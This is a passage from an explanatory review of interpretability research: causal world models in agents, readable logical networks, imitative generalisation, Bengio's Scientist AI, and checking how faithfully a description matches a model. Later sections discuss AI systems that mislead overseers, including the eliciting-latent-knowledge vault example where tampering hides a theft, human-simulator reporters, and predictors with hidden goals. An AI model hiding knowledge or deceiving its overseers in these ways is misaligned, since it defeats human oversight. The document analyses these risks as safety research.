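They tested the method in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden true-or-false variables. Even when the agent could lose up to 30% of the difference in expected payoff between its two options, the method got the arrow's direction right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers simulated these agents by calculating the best decision and sometimes replacing it with the other one. The experiment shows that the procedure works when its conditions hold,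 but not that any trained network meets those conditions.

Richens and Everitt hope that the result will help close the gap between what models can do and what people understand. They mention AlphaFold, which has not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry, according to work they cite. But the guarantee applies only to agents known to do well under the interventions. Finding out whether a medical agent does well when doctors withhold a treatment normally requires withholding the treatment and seeing what happens to the patients, which is the experiment that recovering causal claims from the agent was supposed to replace. Testing the agent on a few interventions and trusting it on the others would save some experiments, but the theorem doesn't justify that trust.

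The theorem also doesn't remove the limits of observational data. An agent trained only on the records of diseases A and B can't know which causes the other, so it can't reliably bet well after one of them is cured. Richens and Everitt make the general point that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and so can't cope with such changes.

### What an agent with many goals must know

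In a second theorem, the goal changes instead of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. The world model they recover is a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action.

The proof also finds the point at which an agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with some unknown probability. In a simplified version of the proof, a researcher asks the robot to step left or right and then press the button 20 times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot's first step shows which outcome it considers more likely.

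If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most five openings in 20 presses is 42%, so a perfect agent steps right when k is 5. The chance of at most six is 61%, so it steps left when k is 6. The researcher uses this switch to estimate the probability as (6 − 0.5)/20 = 0.275. With 200 presses, the switch comes at 60 and the estimate is 0.2975.

For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove this limit on the error:

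```
error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

P is the true probability, and n is the number of steps in the longest goal the agent can handle. A goal with 50 presses counts as 101 steps. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of a perfect one, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 with 101 steps and 0.022 with 1,001 steps. An agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one on goals with 1,001 steps still gives an error of at most 0.029, so pursuing long goals, even unreliably, requires an accurate model.

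Rare events are an exception. If an action has one chance in 1,000 of causing an accident, the limit on the error for 101 steps and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent could do well by this standard and have learned almost nothing about the accident, which may be what people most want to understand.

Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need such a model. If the goal is to open a door immediately, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to open it, and we can't tell from its choice whether that action has a 30% or 90% chance of working. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't recover anything useful about the probabilities from such an agent.

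The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state completely, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition fails for patients, because a patient who dies can't return to an earlier state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

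The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and the researchers then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices. These are the average errors:

| Longest goal tested | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
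| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. Increasing goal length beyond about 100 barely reduced the error, probably because the recovered model had become about as accurate as the agent's own. Each agent had its own model because the researchers had built it to learn a table of probabilities and plan with it. They then recovered the table without looking at it. This is a fair test of the recovery method, but weak evidence about networks that nobody designed to have a world model.

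The recovered table describes the effects of actions, so it contains some causal knowledge. For a medical agent that met the conditions, the table would include what happens to asthmatics sent home. But it wouldn't show whether fever causes fatigue or fatigue causes fever when both appear at the same moment. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing this, as long as nobody changes how fever and fatigue are related. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed one.

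### Graphs of how an agent behaves

Both theorems concern what an agent must know about the world, but a graph can also summarise how an agent behaves. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) draw such graphs for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two sides gather resources, build barracks and produce fighting units.

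Experts choose the variables, such as the number of barracks on the blue side. The program records many games and considers every pair of variables. For blue barracks and blue light units, for example, it fits a statistical model that predicts the change in light units from the number of barracks and all the other variables. It then uses the model to estimate how that change would differ if there were more barracks. If at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign, it draws an arrow from barracks to light units. One graph summarises all the games, and smaller graphs show the estimated effects in a particular situation.

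In one situation, the graph had arrows from blue barracks to blue ranged units, and from blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. In the moves that followed, a ranged unit from a new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit. The researchers also simulated producing more blue heavy units, and one of these destroyed a red heavy unit, as the graph implied. These two examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often the arrows are right.

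Zhang and colleagues tested more systematically whether the graphs could predict the agents' actions. In a smaller version of MicroRTS, the graph's predictions were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. On CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the decision tree did better, at 94.1% to the graph's 91.4%. The graphs beat the decision trees only in the three more complex games.

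The researchers say that the graphs describe the agent's behaviour in the recorded games and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. This restriction is important because the graph could look the same whether the agent represents the effect of ranged units on red heavy units or produces them whenever it has a barracks only because that earned rewards in training.

The arrows also reflect both the rules of the game and the habits of the players. If blue never attacked heavy units with ranged ones, the records would show no effect, even though the rules allow one. The asthma rule has the same problem, because it reflects both the biology of pneumonia and the habits of doctors. The method also assumes that the chosen variables include every confounder. Zhang and colleagues therefore added elapsed game time, since many things increase together as a game goes on.

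Eight experienced players of strategy games then tried to predict what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight answers were right with the graphs, compared with four of eight without them, even though players without the graphs could look back at earlier moves and see scores for how much each variable mattered. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and eight answers in each condition are too few for a firm conclusion. One player was confused by a pair of arrows showing that heavy and ranged units each reduced the other, until the experimenter explained that the arrows represented a trade-off in which units to produce.

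### Asking a language model for the graph

Language models are trained on a great deal of text that reports the results of interventions. A model trained on reports of drug trials can therefore encode the fact that a drug lowers blood pressure without being trained on any patients' data. The simplest way to get a causal graph from such a model is to name the variables and ask, for each pair, whether one causes the other.

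By early 2024, language models had achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on tests of causal reasoning, according to Richens and Everitt, who cite a 2023 study by Kıcıman and colleagues. They add that researchers disagreed about whether this was genuine causal reasoning. The title of a sceptical 2023 paper by Zečević and colleagues calls the models "causal parrots" that "may talk causality but are not causal". A model can correctly answer whether smoking causes lung cancer, or the reverse, by repeating what thousands of texts say, without working anything out from evidence.

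In response to this objection, Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues (2025) used a language model only to collect causal claims that people had made. Their paper, *Causal Cartographer*, cites several studies in which language models did poorly at discovering causal relations beyond what they already knew, and at applying causal knowledge in unfamiliar conditions. These studies predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. The model read reports of 500 news events from 2020 related to oil prices. For each report, it listed the variables, matched them with any already in the graph, and added the causal relations that the text stated or implied. The resulting graph had 975 variables and 1,337 arrows.

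Such a graph can connect claims that no single article connects. One chain links biofuel demand to palm oil prices and then to food prices, with different reports supplying different parts. This could suggest something new to a reader, but it needs checking, because biofuel demand may have affected palm oil prices in one country and palm oil prices may have affected food prices in another. Journalists can also be wrong about causes. If a newspaper reported the asthma rule as a medical discovery, that report would add a misleading arrow to the graph.

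The model was also instructed to list confounders that the text didn't mention, which it could get only from its own knowledge. The parrot objection therefore applies to that part of the graph as much as to a graph made by questioning the model directly.

To test claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, Gendron and colleagues look for two reports that are alike in some respects and different in others. Suppose demand for oil collapses in both reports, but producers cut their output only in the first. The price in the second report is then used as the price the first would have had without the cut. This works only if the listed variables completely determine the price. If a war had also begun between the two reports, the comparison would be misleading, because the war could have changed the price too.

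People can learn from a model that repeats published results, since a doctor, for example, may not know them. These results can also help answer causal questions that the available data can't. If records can't show whether A causes B or B causes A, a model can repeat the finding of a trial in which curing A reduced B, which provides the evidence from an intervention that the records lack. But a model that only repeats what is known can't provide causal knowledge that nobody has.

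Researchers can test whether a model is reasoning or remembering by renaming the variables. The pneumonia story is so well known that a model asked about asthma can probably explain the mistake. A harder test would call asthma "condition K" and intensive care "procedure M". It would present the invented records from the first hospital, state that only condition K affects who gets procedure M, and ask how many of 1,000 patients with condition K would die without the procedure. The answer is 200, and the model can't get it by remembering what people have written about asthma.

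The data in the test must also be enough to determine the answer. If researchers gave a model the counts for diseases A and B under invented names and asked which disease caused the other, the best reply would be that the data don't determine it. A model that confidently chose a direction would be guessing, even if its guess matched the researchers' graph. To test whether a model can discover the direction of causation, they would have to include the results of an intervention, such as the share of patients with B after doctors had cured A.

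## Training models to state what they know

The methods described so far all try to work out what a finished model has learned. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should avoid needing such methods. As Leandro summarises her view, the right response to an opaque medical model is to require one that people can read instead of adding an explanation.

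The argument depends on the differences between an explanation and the model it explains. Extracted rules may disagree with the model or agree with it for different reasons. If a hospital found rules that matched its diagnostic network on every patient, it could use the rules instead of the network. It could also replace the network with rules that sometimes disagreed with it but were just as accurate, as NeuroRule's often were. Either way, the hospital would be better off with a model it could read. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s also chose a readable model, logistic regression, over their more accurate networks.

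The usual objection to readable models is that they work for tables, where every column already means something to a doctor, but not for raw images, text or games. No short formula over pixels recognises a bedroom, and nobody has written readable rules that play Go as well as the best programs. For these inputs, designers who insist on a readable model must either accept much lower accuracy or use an opaque network to turn the input into predicates, so that only the reasoning about those predicates is readable.

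### Networks that become formulas

Leandro's networks are readable because training pushes their weights towards values that turn each unit into a logical operation. They use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

```
not x    = 1 − x
x and y  = max(0, x + y − 1)
x or y   = min(1, x + y)
```

A unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. If a unit has two inputs, x and y, both with weight 1, it computes "x and y" when the constant is −1 and "x or y" when the constant is 0. A weight of −1, with a suitable change in the constant, puts a "not" in front of an input, and a weight of 0 drops the input. When every unit has this form, the network can be read as a logical formula without any approximation. The reader has to get used to the logic,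 in which joining two half-true statements with "and" gives a completely false one.

Whole-number weights alone don't guarantee an exact reading. For example, a unit with three inputs, weights of 1 and a constant of −1 fires when at least two inputs are true, if the inputs are simply true or false. "All three" would need a constant of −2, and "at least one" a constant of 0. Leandro's program splits such a unit into units with two inputs and keeps the closest candidate it finds. One candidate is "(x or y) and z", which is wrong for one of the eight possible combinations of inputs, where x and y are true and z is false. Leandro scores closeness as e^(−average error), which is 1 for an exact reading and e^(−1/8), or 0.88, for this candidate.

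Leandro compared three ways of getting whole-number weights:

- **A fast optimiser with shortcuts.** Shortcuts add a layer's input to its output. The unit that joins the two always has two weights of 1, so it is readable as "and" or "or" if its constant settles at −1 or 0. The other weights may never get close to whole numbers, and on one of six datasets they never did.
- **Rounding during training.** The network computes with rounded weights while training adjusts unrounded copies. This always ends in whole numbers, but usually not in units that have an exact reading.
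- **Penalties.** Training adds a cost for weights that are far from −1, 0 and 1, and another for weights that aren't 0. On five of the six datasets, the penalties removed so many weights that the network gave every example the same answer.

In all the experiments on real and benchmark data, only one run produced a completely exact formula. That run used the fast optimiser on MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots, and the formula amounts to "not (body shape or jacket colour)". The formula classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, while the ten runs averaged 71.4%.

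Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the data, but only the benchmark's training examples contain noise. The rule behind MONK-3 accepts robots whose jacket isn't blue and whose body isn't octagonal, as well as any robot with a green jacket and a sword. The second part adds exactly 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%. The network had apparently learned the first part and missed the second. An advantage of readable models is that anyone who knows the true rule can see what is missing, as they can here because the formula is exact and short. However, the printed formula doesn't specify which body shape and colour it means, so even an exact formula needs careful labels.

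The results on heart disease are less encouraging. Leandro presents a formula with five medical measurements that was right for 85% of the test patients. But the paper's summary reports that the method that produced it was 60.0% accurate in all ten runs, and the two figures can't both describe the same runs. The best method averaged 60.7%, the same as calling every test patient healthy. Rudin's argument depends on readable models being about as accurate as opaque ones, and these mostly weren't.

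### Leaving gaps in a formula

*Logic of Hypotheses* gets more accurate results by letting a person write part of the formula and leaving training to choose the rest. Square brackets mark the choices:

```
[a, b] and [c, d] and not e
```

This stands for four formulas, because training must pick either a or b, and either c or d. Someone who trusts a rule can write it without brackets. Someone who is unsure about a rule can write [rule, true], which lets training drop it, and someone who knows nothing can offer every input as an option everywhere.

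During training, each option has a weight between 0 and 1, and exactly one option in each bracket has a weight above 0.5. The finished formula keeps that option and drops the others. Replacing the fractional weights in this way could change the network's answers, but the method prevents this by computing "and" as the smaller of two values and "or" as the larger. Suppose an option's weight is 0.6 and its truth value is 0.7. A network that multiplies them gets 0.42, which rounds to false, even though 0.6 and 0.7 each round to true. Taking the smaller value gives 0.6, which rounds to true. When a network uses only smaller and larger values, rounding before or after the calculation always gives the same result, so the formula's answers match the network's rounded answers.

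The researchers compared their networks on 12 tabular tasks with ordinary neural networks and with MLLP, a similar logical network that multiplies. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed cases and false alarms:

| Model | Average score in training form | Average score of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.89 | none |
| MLLP | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Logic of Hypotheses | 0.85 | 0.85 |

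MLLP performed better as a network, but it no longer led once the researchers extracted its rules. The rules from Logic of Hypotheses scored 0.04 lower on average than the ordinary network, and nearly all of that gap came from three tasks: chess endgames, Connect Four and letter recognition. On the other nine tasks, the scores differed by at most 0.02. These results support Rudin's view for ordinary tabular data and the reply to it for games and perception, although the rules did about as well as the network on tic-tac-toe.

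The formulas were short enough to read on most tasks. In a separate comparison on the telescope data, they averaged 31 alternatives with about three conditions each, while MLLP's had 74 alternatives.

To handle images, the researchers fed the output of an ordinary image network into the formula. In the tic-tac-toe task with handwritten symbols, they trained the whole system with whether X had won as the only label, and the best version found the correct formula in 4 of 30 runs. A high score before the formula is read out does not guarantee good rules. A rival kind of logical network scored 0.96 in its training form but 0.37 as a formula.

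A formula can also help determine what the outputs of an opaque image network mean. In an invented task about wildfires, the researchers supplied the correct rule, which mentioned forest and dry vegetation, and trained the system only on whether the risk was high. The image network learned to recognise forest and dry vegetation without seeing either labelled. A reader can then check the reasoning in full, but still has to trust the network to identify them correctly.

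### Searching for a text that helps people predict

A large language model knows too much to fit in a formula over a few dozen inputs, but a text might hold it. In 2021 Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described a way to produce such a text through training in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on an idea of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Barnes was concerned that a model that knows more than its overseers can suggest plans that look good to them but have bad consequences they can't foresee. Training the model to answer the overseers' questions only partly solves this problem, because they can train it only on questions that people can answer.

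Christiano's diagnosis, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses, is that neural networks start from the wrong prior. A prior is a judgement of how plausible each hypothesis is before one sees the data. When several hypotheses fit the data, a network settles on one that suits its architecture and training, which may not be one that people would find believable. Imitative generalisation lets people's judgement decide instead:

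1. A program proposes a text of background knowledge.
2. People read the text and use it to predict the outcomes of recorded cases. A model that has learned to imitate them makes most of these predictions, because the search has to try a great many texts.
3. The text's score is its plausibility to people multiplied by the probability that their predictions gave to the recorded outcomes.
4. The program changes the text and repeats the process until the score stops improving. People, or the model that imitates them, then use the best text to predict new cases.

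The first hospital's records of pneumonia patients can serve as an example. Suppose they cover 1,000 patients with asthma, of whom 58 died, and 1,000 without, of whom 104 died. They don't mention treatment. Someone who thinks that asthma makes no difference would give everyone the same risk, 8.1%. Someone who expects the two groups to differ as they did gives these outcomes about 1,300 times as much probability. With invented figures for plausibility, three texts would compare like this:

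| Text | Plausibility | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma makes no difference | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Asthma protects people from pneumonia | 0.1 | 1,300 | 130 |
| Asthma is dangerous, but most asthmatics here get intensive care | 5 | 1,300 | 6,500 |

The last two texts fit the records equally well, so the choice between them depends on people's medical knowledge. That choice matters when a doctor considers sending an asthmatic patient home. A network trained on the records would predict a low risk, while a doctor who has read the chosen text would correctly predict a high one. The correct prediction comes from knowledge that people already had and that ordinary training ignores, not from new information in the records.

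The same feature could work against discoveries, because a true text that people find absurd starts with a low score and is selected only if it predicts much better than its rivals. Scientists treat surprising theories in roughly the same way, so this seems acceptable when data are plentiful, but it would often suppress an unfamiliar truth when data are scarce.

In imitative generalisation, people use the text to make predictions, so the predictions get worse if the text leaves out something important. It might seem simpler to train a model to give explanations with its predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but nothing would then tie an explanation to the reasoning that produced the prediction.

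The text may also become too large to read, because to match a strong model it would have to contain everything the model uses, including thousands of small regularities that each improve a few predictions. Judging whether the whole text is plausible might be even harder than reading it. Even if a text made 1,000 independent claims that were each 99% likely, the chance that all were true would be only about 1 in 23,000, and real claims support and contradict one another, so multiplying their probabilities wouldn't give a meaningful figure. People might only need to judge whether a particular change makes the text more or less believable, and AI assistants could help them. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed combining the technique with debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge might then need to read only the disputed passages.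 However, this help would make the reader depend on other AI systems. *Notes on Learning the Prior* also describes the original idea as very high-level, with many details still to work out.

### Keeping several theories in play

Yoshua Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, also makes a model's hypotheses explicit, but it doesn't settle on a single best one. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* starts from the fact that several causal graphs can fit the same observational data equally well. A model trained in the ordinary way tends to pick one explanation and ignore the others, so it can be confidently wrong when someone acts on its predictions.

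The Bayesian alternative gives every hypothesis a prior probability, which favours short descriptions by halving with each extra binary digit. After each new observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1 to get the posterior.

Suppose again that there are two diseases, A and B, and that either A causes B or B causes A, with equal probability. After doctors cure A, 20% of patients would have B if A causes B, and 40% would if B causes A. The Bayesian prediction is the average, 30%. Now suppose doctors cure ten patients of A and two of them have B. This result is about 2.5 times as likely if A causes B, so the probability that A causes B rises to 71% and the prediction falls to 26%. The probability that B causes A is still 29%.

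Continuing to consider an unlikely theory matters most when it predicts harm. Suppose a theory with a 95% probability of being true predicts that a treatment is harmless, but another with a 5% probability predicts that it kills nine patients in ten. The probability that the second theory is true and a given patient dies is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Bengio would have the AI reject any action for which this combined probability is above some low threshold for even one theory.

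Nobody can list every possible theory, so Bengio would train a neural network to approximate the posterior over theories. If the network includes a false theory, it may be too cautious. Missing a true theory is much worse. It is also harder to notice, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never propose it for checking. Bengio would partly address this by making sure the network includes every theory in the scientific literature, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too.

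The preference for short descriptions should also make theories more readable. The description of a known theory can be as short as a reference to a published paper, and that of a new theory is shorter if it builds on existing concepts. But the same preference also counts against concepts that only the machine has, which Been Kim considers the most valuable to learn.

### Separating claims from facts

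*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented Scientist AI as an alternative to building agents, and listed safer research on even smarter AI among its uses. The most detailed version is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. In it, every statement that is either true or false is a variable, and the predictor outputs the probability of one statement given others.

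Most training text would be recorded as a claim that somebody made. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would be recorded as that society's claim, with its date. Whether the Earth does accelerate upwards would be a separate variable, which the predictor has to estimate. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would be recorded as facts. The predictor would learn to explain why the society wrote its text, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue it. The truth of a claim is often part of the best explanation for why many people make it.

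A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that bear on a question. Suppose someone asks how likely a patient is to have a stroke while taking a certain drug. The Explainer proposes "the drug lowers blood pressure", and the predictor gives that statement a probability of 80%. If the risk of a stroke is 5% when the statement is true and 10% when it is false, the answer is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%. The reader sees the statement along with the 6% and can dispute the statement.

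People would ask this system questions, whereas users of microscope AI look inside a model. In both proposals, training should never reward a model for what its outputs cause. Bengio and colleagues require fixed training data and rule out choosing between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training does not favor one effect over another.

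### What LawZero has proved and what it has built

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, even behind a guardrail that withholds answers it judges too risky. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm. The theorem is:

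```
chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

If a vast number of predictors with random starting weights were grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share within any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof is short, because no group's share can exceed C × R after training, so the average over all groups can't either.

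The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If a predictor had a 1% chance of making each error independently, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They warn that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because one mistaken belief about what harms people could cause all 10,000 at once. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. That is reasonable, but they accept that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They also accept that experiments could show that R is too large but couldn't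 by themselves show that it is small.

The parts of the case have quite different standing:

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has no preference between future outcomes that the prior treats alike | Proved within the paper's model |
| With enough training, the predictor is rarely confident where the posterior is not | Proved, if training converges to the posterior |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if a finite C exists |
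| C and R are small | Argued informally |
| "X is true" means to the predictor what it means to people | Assumed, with tests proposed |
| A program that sorts text into claims and facts | Specified only as a list of requirements |

The paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from an existing language model, except perhaps in tests, so the predictor would have to learn language from newly sorted data.

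In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, LawZero says the result shows that the chance of a dangerous system is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. But the theorem would still be true if C × R were greater than 1, and it would then guarantee nothing. LawZero does state that the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

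An honest predictor could also be wrong. Its posterior depends on the prior and the data, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, the predictor may report that there is none.

### Whether the predictor would report what it knows

A model may contain information that it doesn't report when asked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, but people watching the video can't see it.

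The obvious remedy is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But people can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. The direct translator puts what the AI knows into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

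| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond visibly in place | yes | yes |
| Diamond visibly gone | no | no |
| Diamond gone, camera showing a false picture | no | yes |

Training covers only the first two rows, so it gives no reason to prefer the direct translator over the human simulator. If people make mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when an AI's plans are too sophisticated for any set of sensors to capture.

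The problem is just as serious for people who want to learn from a model as for those who want to control it. A human simulator would be right about everything its trainers understood and would repeat their beliefs about everything else. If asked about an undiscovered cause of a disease, it would give the answer doctors already expect, even if the network had found the real cause.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor has separate variables for "X is true" and "someone would say X", so users can ask for the first. The statements the Explainer proposes must also help predict the data, and their probabilities must be consistent with one another. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion would increase the training error. If the predictor gave "X is true" a hidden meaning, that meaning would have to fit measurements, proofs, translations and contradictory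 claims from many sources, and it would usually take longer to describe than the ordinary meaning.

This reply is fairly strong where measurements can show that people are wrong. If most authors believe that a drug works and trial data show that it doesn't, a predictor that confused truth with opinion would predict the tr results badly. It is much weaker where the data would be the same whether or not people were right. The vault is such a case if every sensor shows the diamond in place. "X is true" could then mean "a well-informed person would conclude X" without loss of accuracy, and the difference would matter only when someone relied on the answer.

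Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem. The predictor's network could contain beliefs that no statement in its language expresses, or compute consequences that never appear in its answers. They argue that their safety bound still holds in such cases, because a hidden goal could cause serious harm only by distorting many estimates of harm. Even if they are right, the bound does not reveal the hidden knowledge. To find it, people would have to look inside the network with the same tools they use on models that were never trained to explain themselves.

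## Checking that the description matches the model

Anyone who plans to rely on a description of a model has to compare it with the model first, whether the description comes from a rule learner or from the model itself. The usual way is to measure the description's fidelity on a sample of inputs.

Fidelity limits how much a model and its description can differ in accuracy. If a model that sorts patients into ill and healthy is right 90% of the time, and a set of rules agrees with it on 95% of patients, the rules are right between 85% and 95% of the time. Accuracy limits fidelity much less. NeuroRule's accuracies for heart disease, 88.0% for the network and 86.8% for the rules, are consistent with any fidelity from 74.8% to 98.8%.

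### What agreement on a sample permits

Fidelity measured on a sample is only an estimate. If rules match a model on 95 of 100 random cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true fidelity runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 matches in 1,000 cases, it runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%.

Perfect agreement on a sample also leaves room for error. If the two disagree on 0.1% of all cases, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 3,000 random cases is:

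```
(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05
```

If the description and the model agree in all 3,000 cases checked, we can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would produce no disagreements less than 5% of the time. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

This limit applies only to the distribution that the sample came from, so testing on 3,000 patients from one hospital doesn't establish it for another. Even within that hospital, a kind of patient who turns up once in 100,000 cases has a 97% chance of being absent from the sample. If the model recommends a dangerous dose for such patients, rules that omit this error will probably pass the test. The sample would need about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including one such patient. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language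 Models* (2024) suggests testing explanations on high-risk inputs instead of the whole distribution, which helps if people know in advance which inputs are risky.

A small average error can also hide a large error on the input being explained. For descriptions that explain a model's output for a single input, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures the average squared difference between the description's predicted probability and the model's over a chosen set of inputs. Suppose a description is off by 0.02 for 99 similar patients and by 0.5 for the patient it is meant to explain. The average squared difference is 0.0029, the same as if the description were off by about 0.05 for all 100 patients.

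Some agreement comes from chance. If a model calls 90% of patients healthy, the rule "everyone is healthy" has a fidelity of 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

The "everyone is healthy" rule has a kappa of 0. Rules that, like the model, call 90% of patients healthy would agree with it on 82% of patients by chance. If they agree on 95%, their kappa is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.72. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires an average kappa of at least 0.8, so these rules would fail. It also requires that the predicted probabilities be closely correlated, that the accuracies differ by no more than three percentage points, and that the rules pass an intervention test.

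A description with high fidelity to a model may still teach people nothing new. Suppose doctors already have a guideline that is right for 85% of patients, and a model that is right for 90% agrees with the guideline on 95%. The guideline then describes the model with 95% fidelity but contains none of what the model learned beyond it. The model's whole advantage lies in the 5% of cases where they disagree. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found this problem when fitting linear formulas to networks' outputs. Some formulas had high fidelity but missed the networks' advantage over simpler models. Several predicted the data less accurately than linear formulas fitted directly to it.

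### Proving that a rule always holds

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including those a sample would miss. For example, a unit might compute 3a + 2b + 2c and fire if the total exceeds 4. To check the rule "if a is at most 0.1 and b and c are at most 0.9, the unit doesn't fire", we only need to find the largest total these limits allow, which is 0.3 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.9. This is below 4, so the rule always holds.

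With several layers, this method can be too cautious. Suppose two units both pass on an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. But a program that uses only the range of each unit calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the output stays below 0.6. If it splits the inputs into those below 0.5 and those above, each unit varies by at most 0.5 within each half. The output then can't exceed 0.5, which proves the claim. The best current verifiers use better bounds, but still split difficult cases in this way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that many verifiers for large networks are sound but incomplete. If the software has no bugs, they never prove a false claim, but they may fail to prove a true one.

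*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) builds such a proof into extraction. In one example, it extracts the rule that a person has a property if they are somebody's father. The program divides all permitted inputs into cases and calculates bounds on the network's values in each case. It accepts a rule only if these bounds determine the answer in every case that can occur. The proof covers families of any size. Suppose each child adds at least 0.4 to a total that the network caps at 1. Three children are enough to reach the cap, so the program only has to check the cases of zero, one, two, and three or more children.

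It is also easy to prove that the description matches the model when both are decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that a computer can quickly test whether two trees always agree by inspecting their leaves. If each tree has 100 leaves, the computer can check all 10,000 pairs of leaves, one from each tree, for a pair whose conditions can both hold for the same input but whose conclusions differ.

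Descriptions of neural networks are harder to check. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) examines three kinds of question about rules for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative sums with zero. Some of the rules have conditions on ranges, weighted sums or whether at least M of N statements hold. Others are monotonicity rules, such as "if x rises, the output doesn't fall".

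| Question | Ranges, weighted sums, M of N | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule hold for this network? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Could any network obey all the rules? | co-NP-hard | easy: always yes |
| Do the rules determine every output? | co-NP-hard | easy: always no |

A network that always gives the same output trivially obeys every monotonicity rule, whatever that output is. Checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for Boolean networks, in which every value is 0 or 1 and every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

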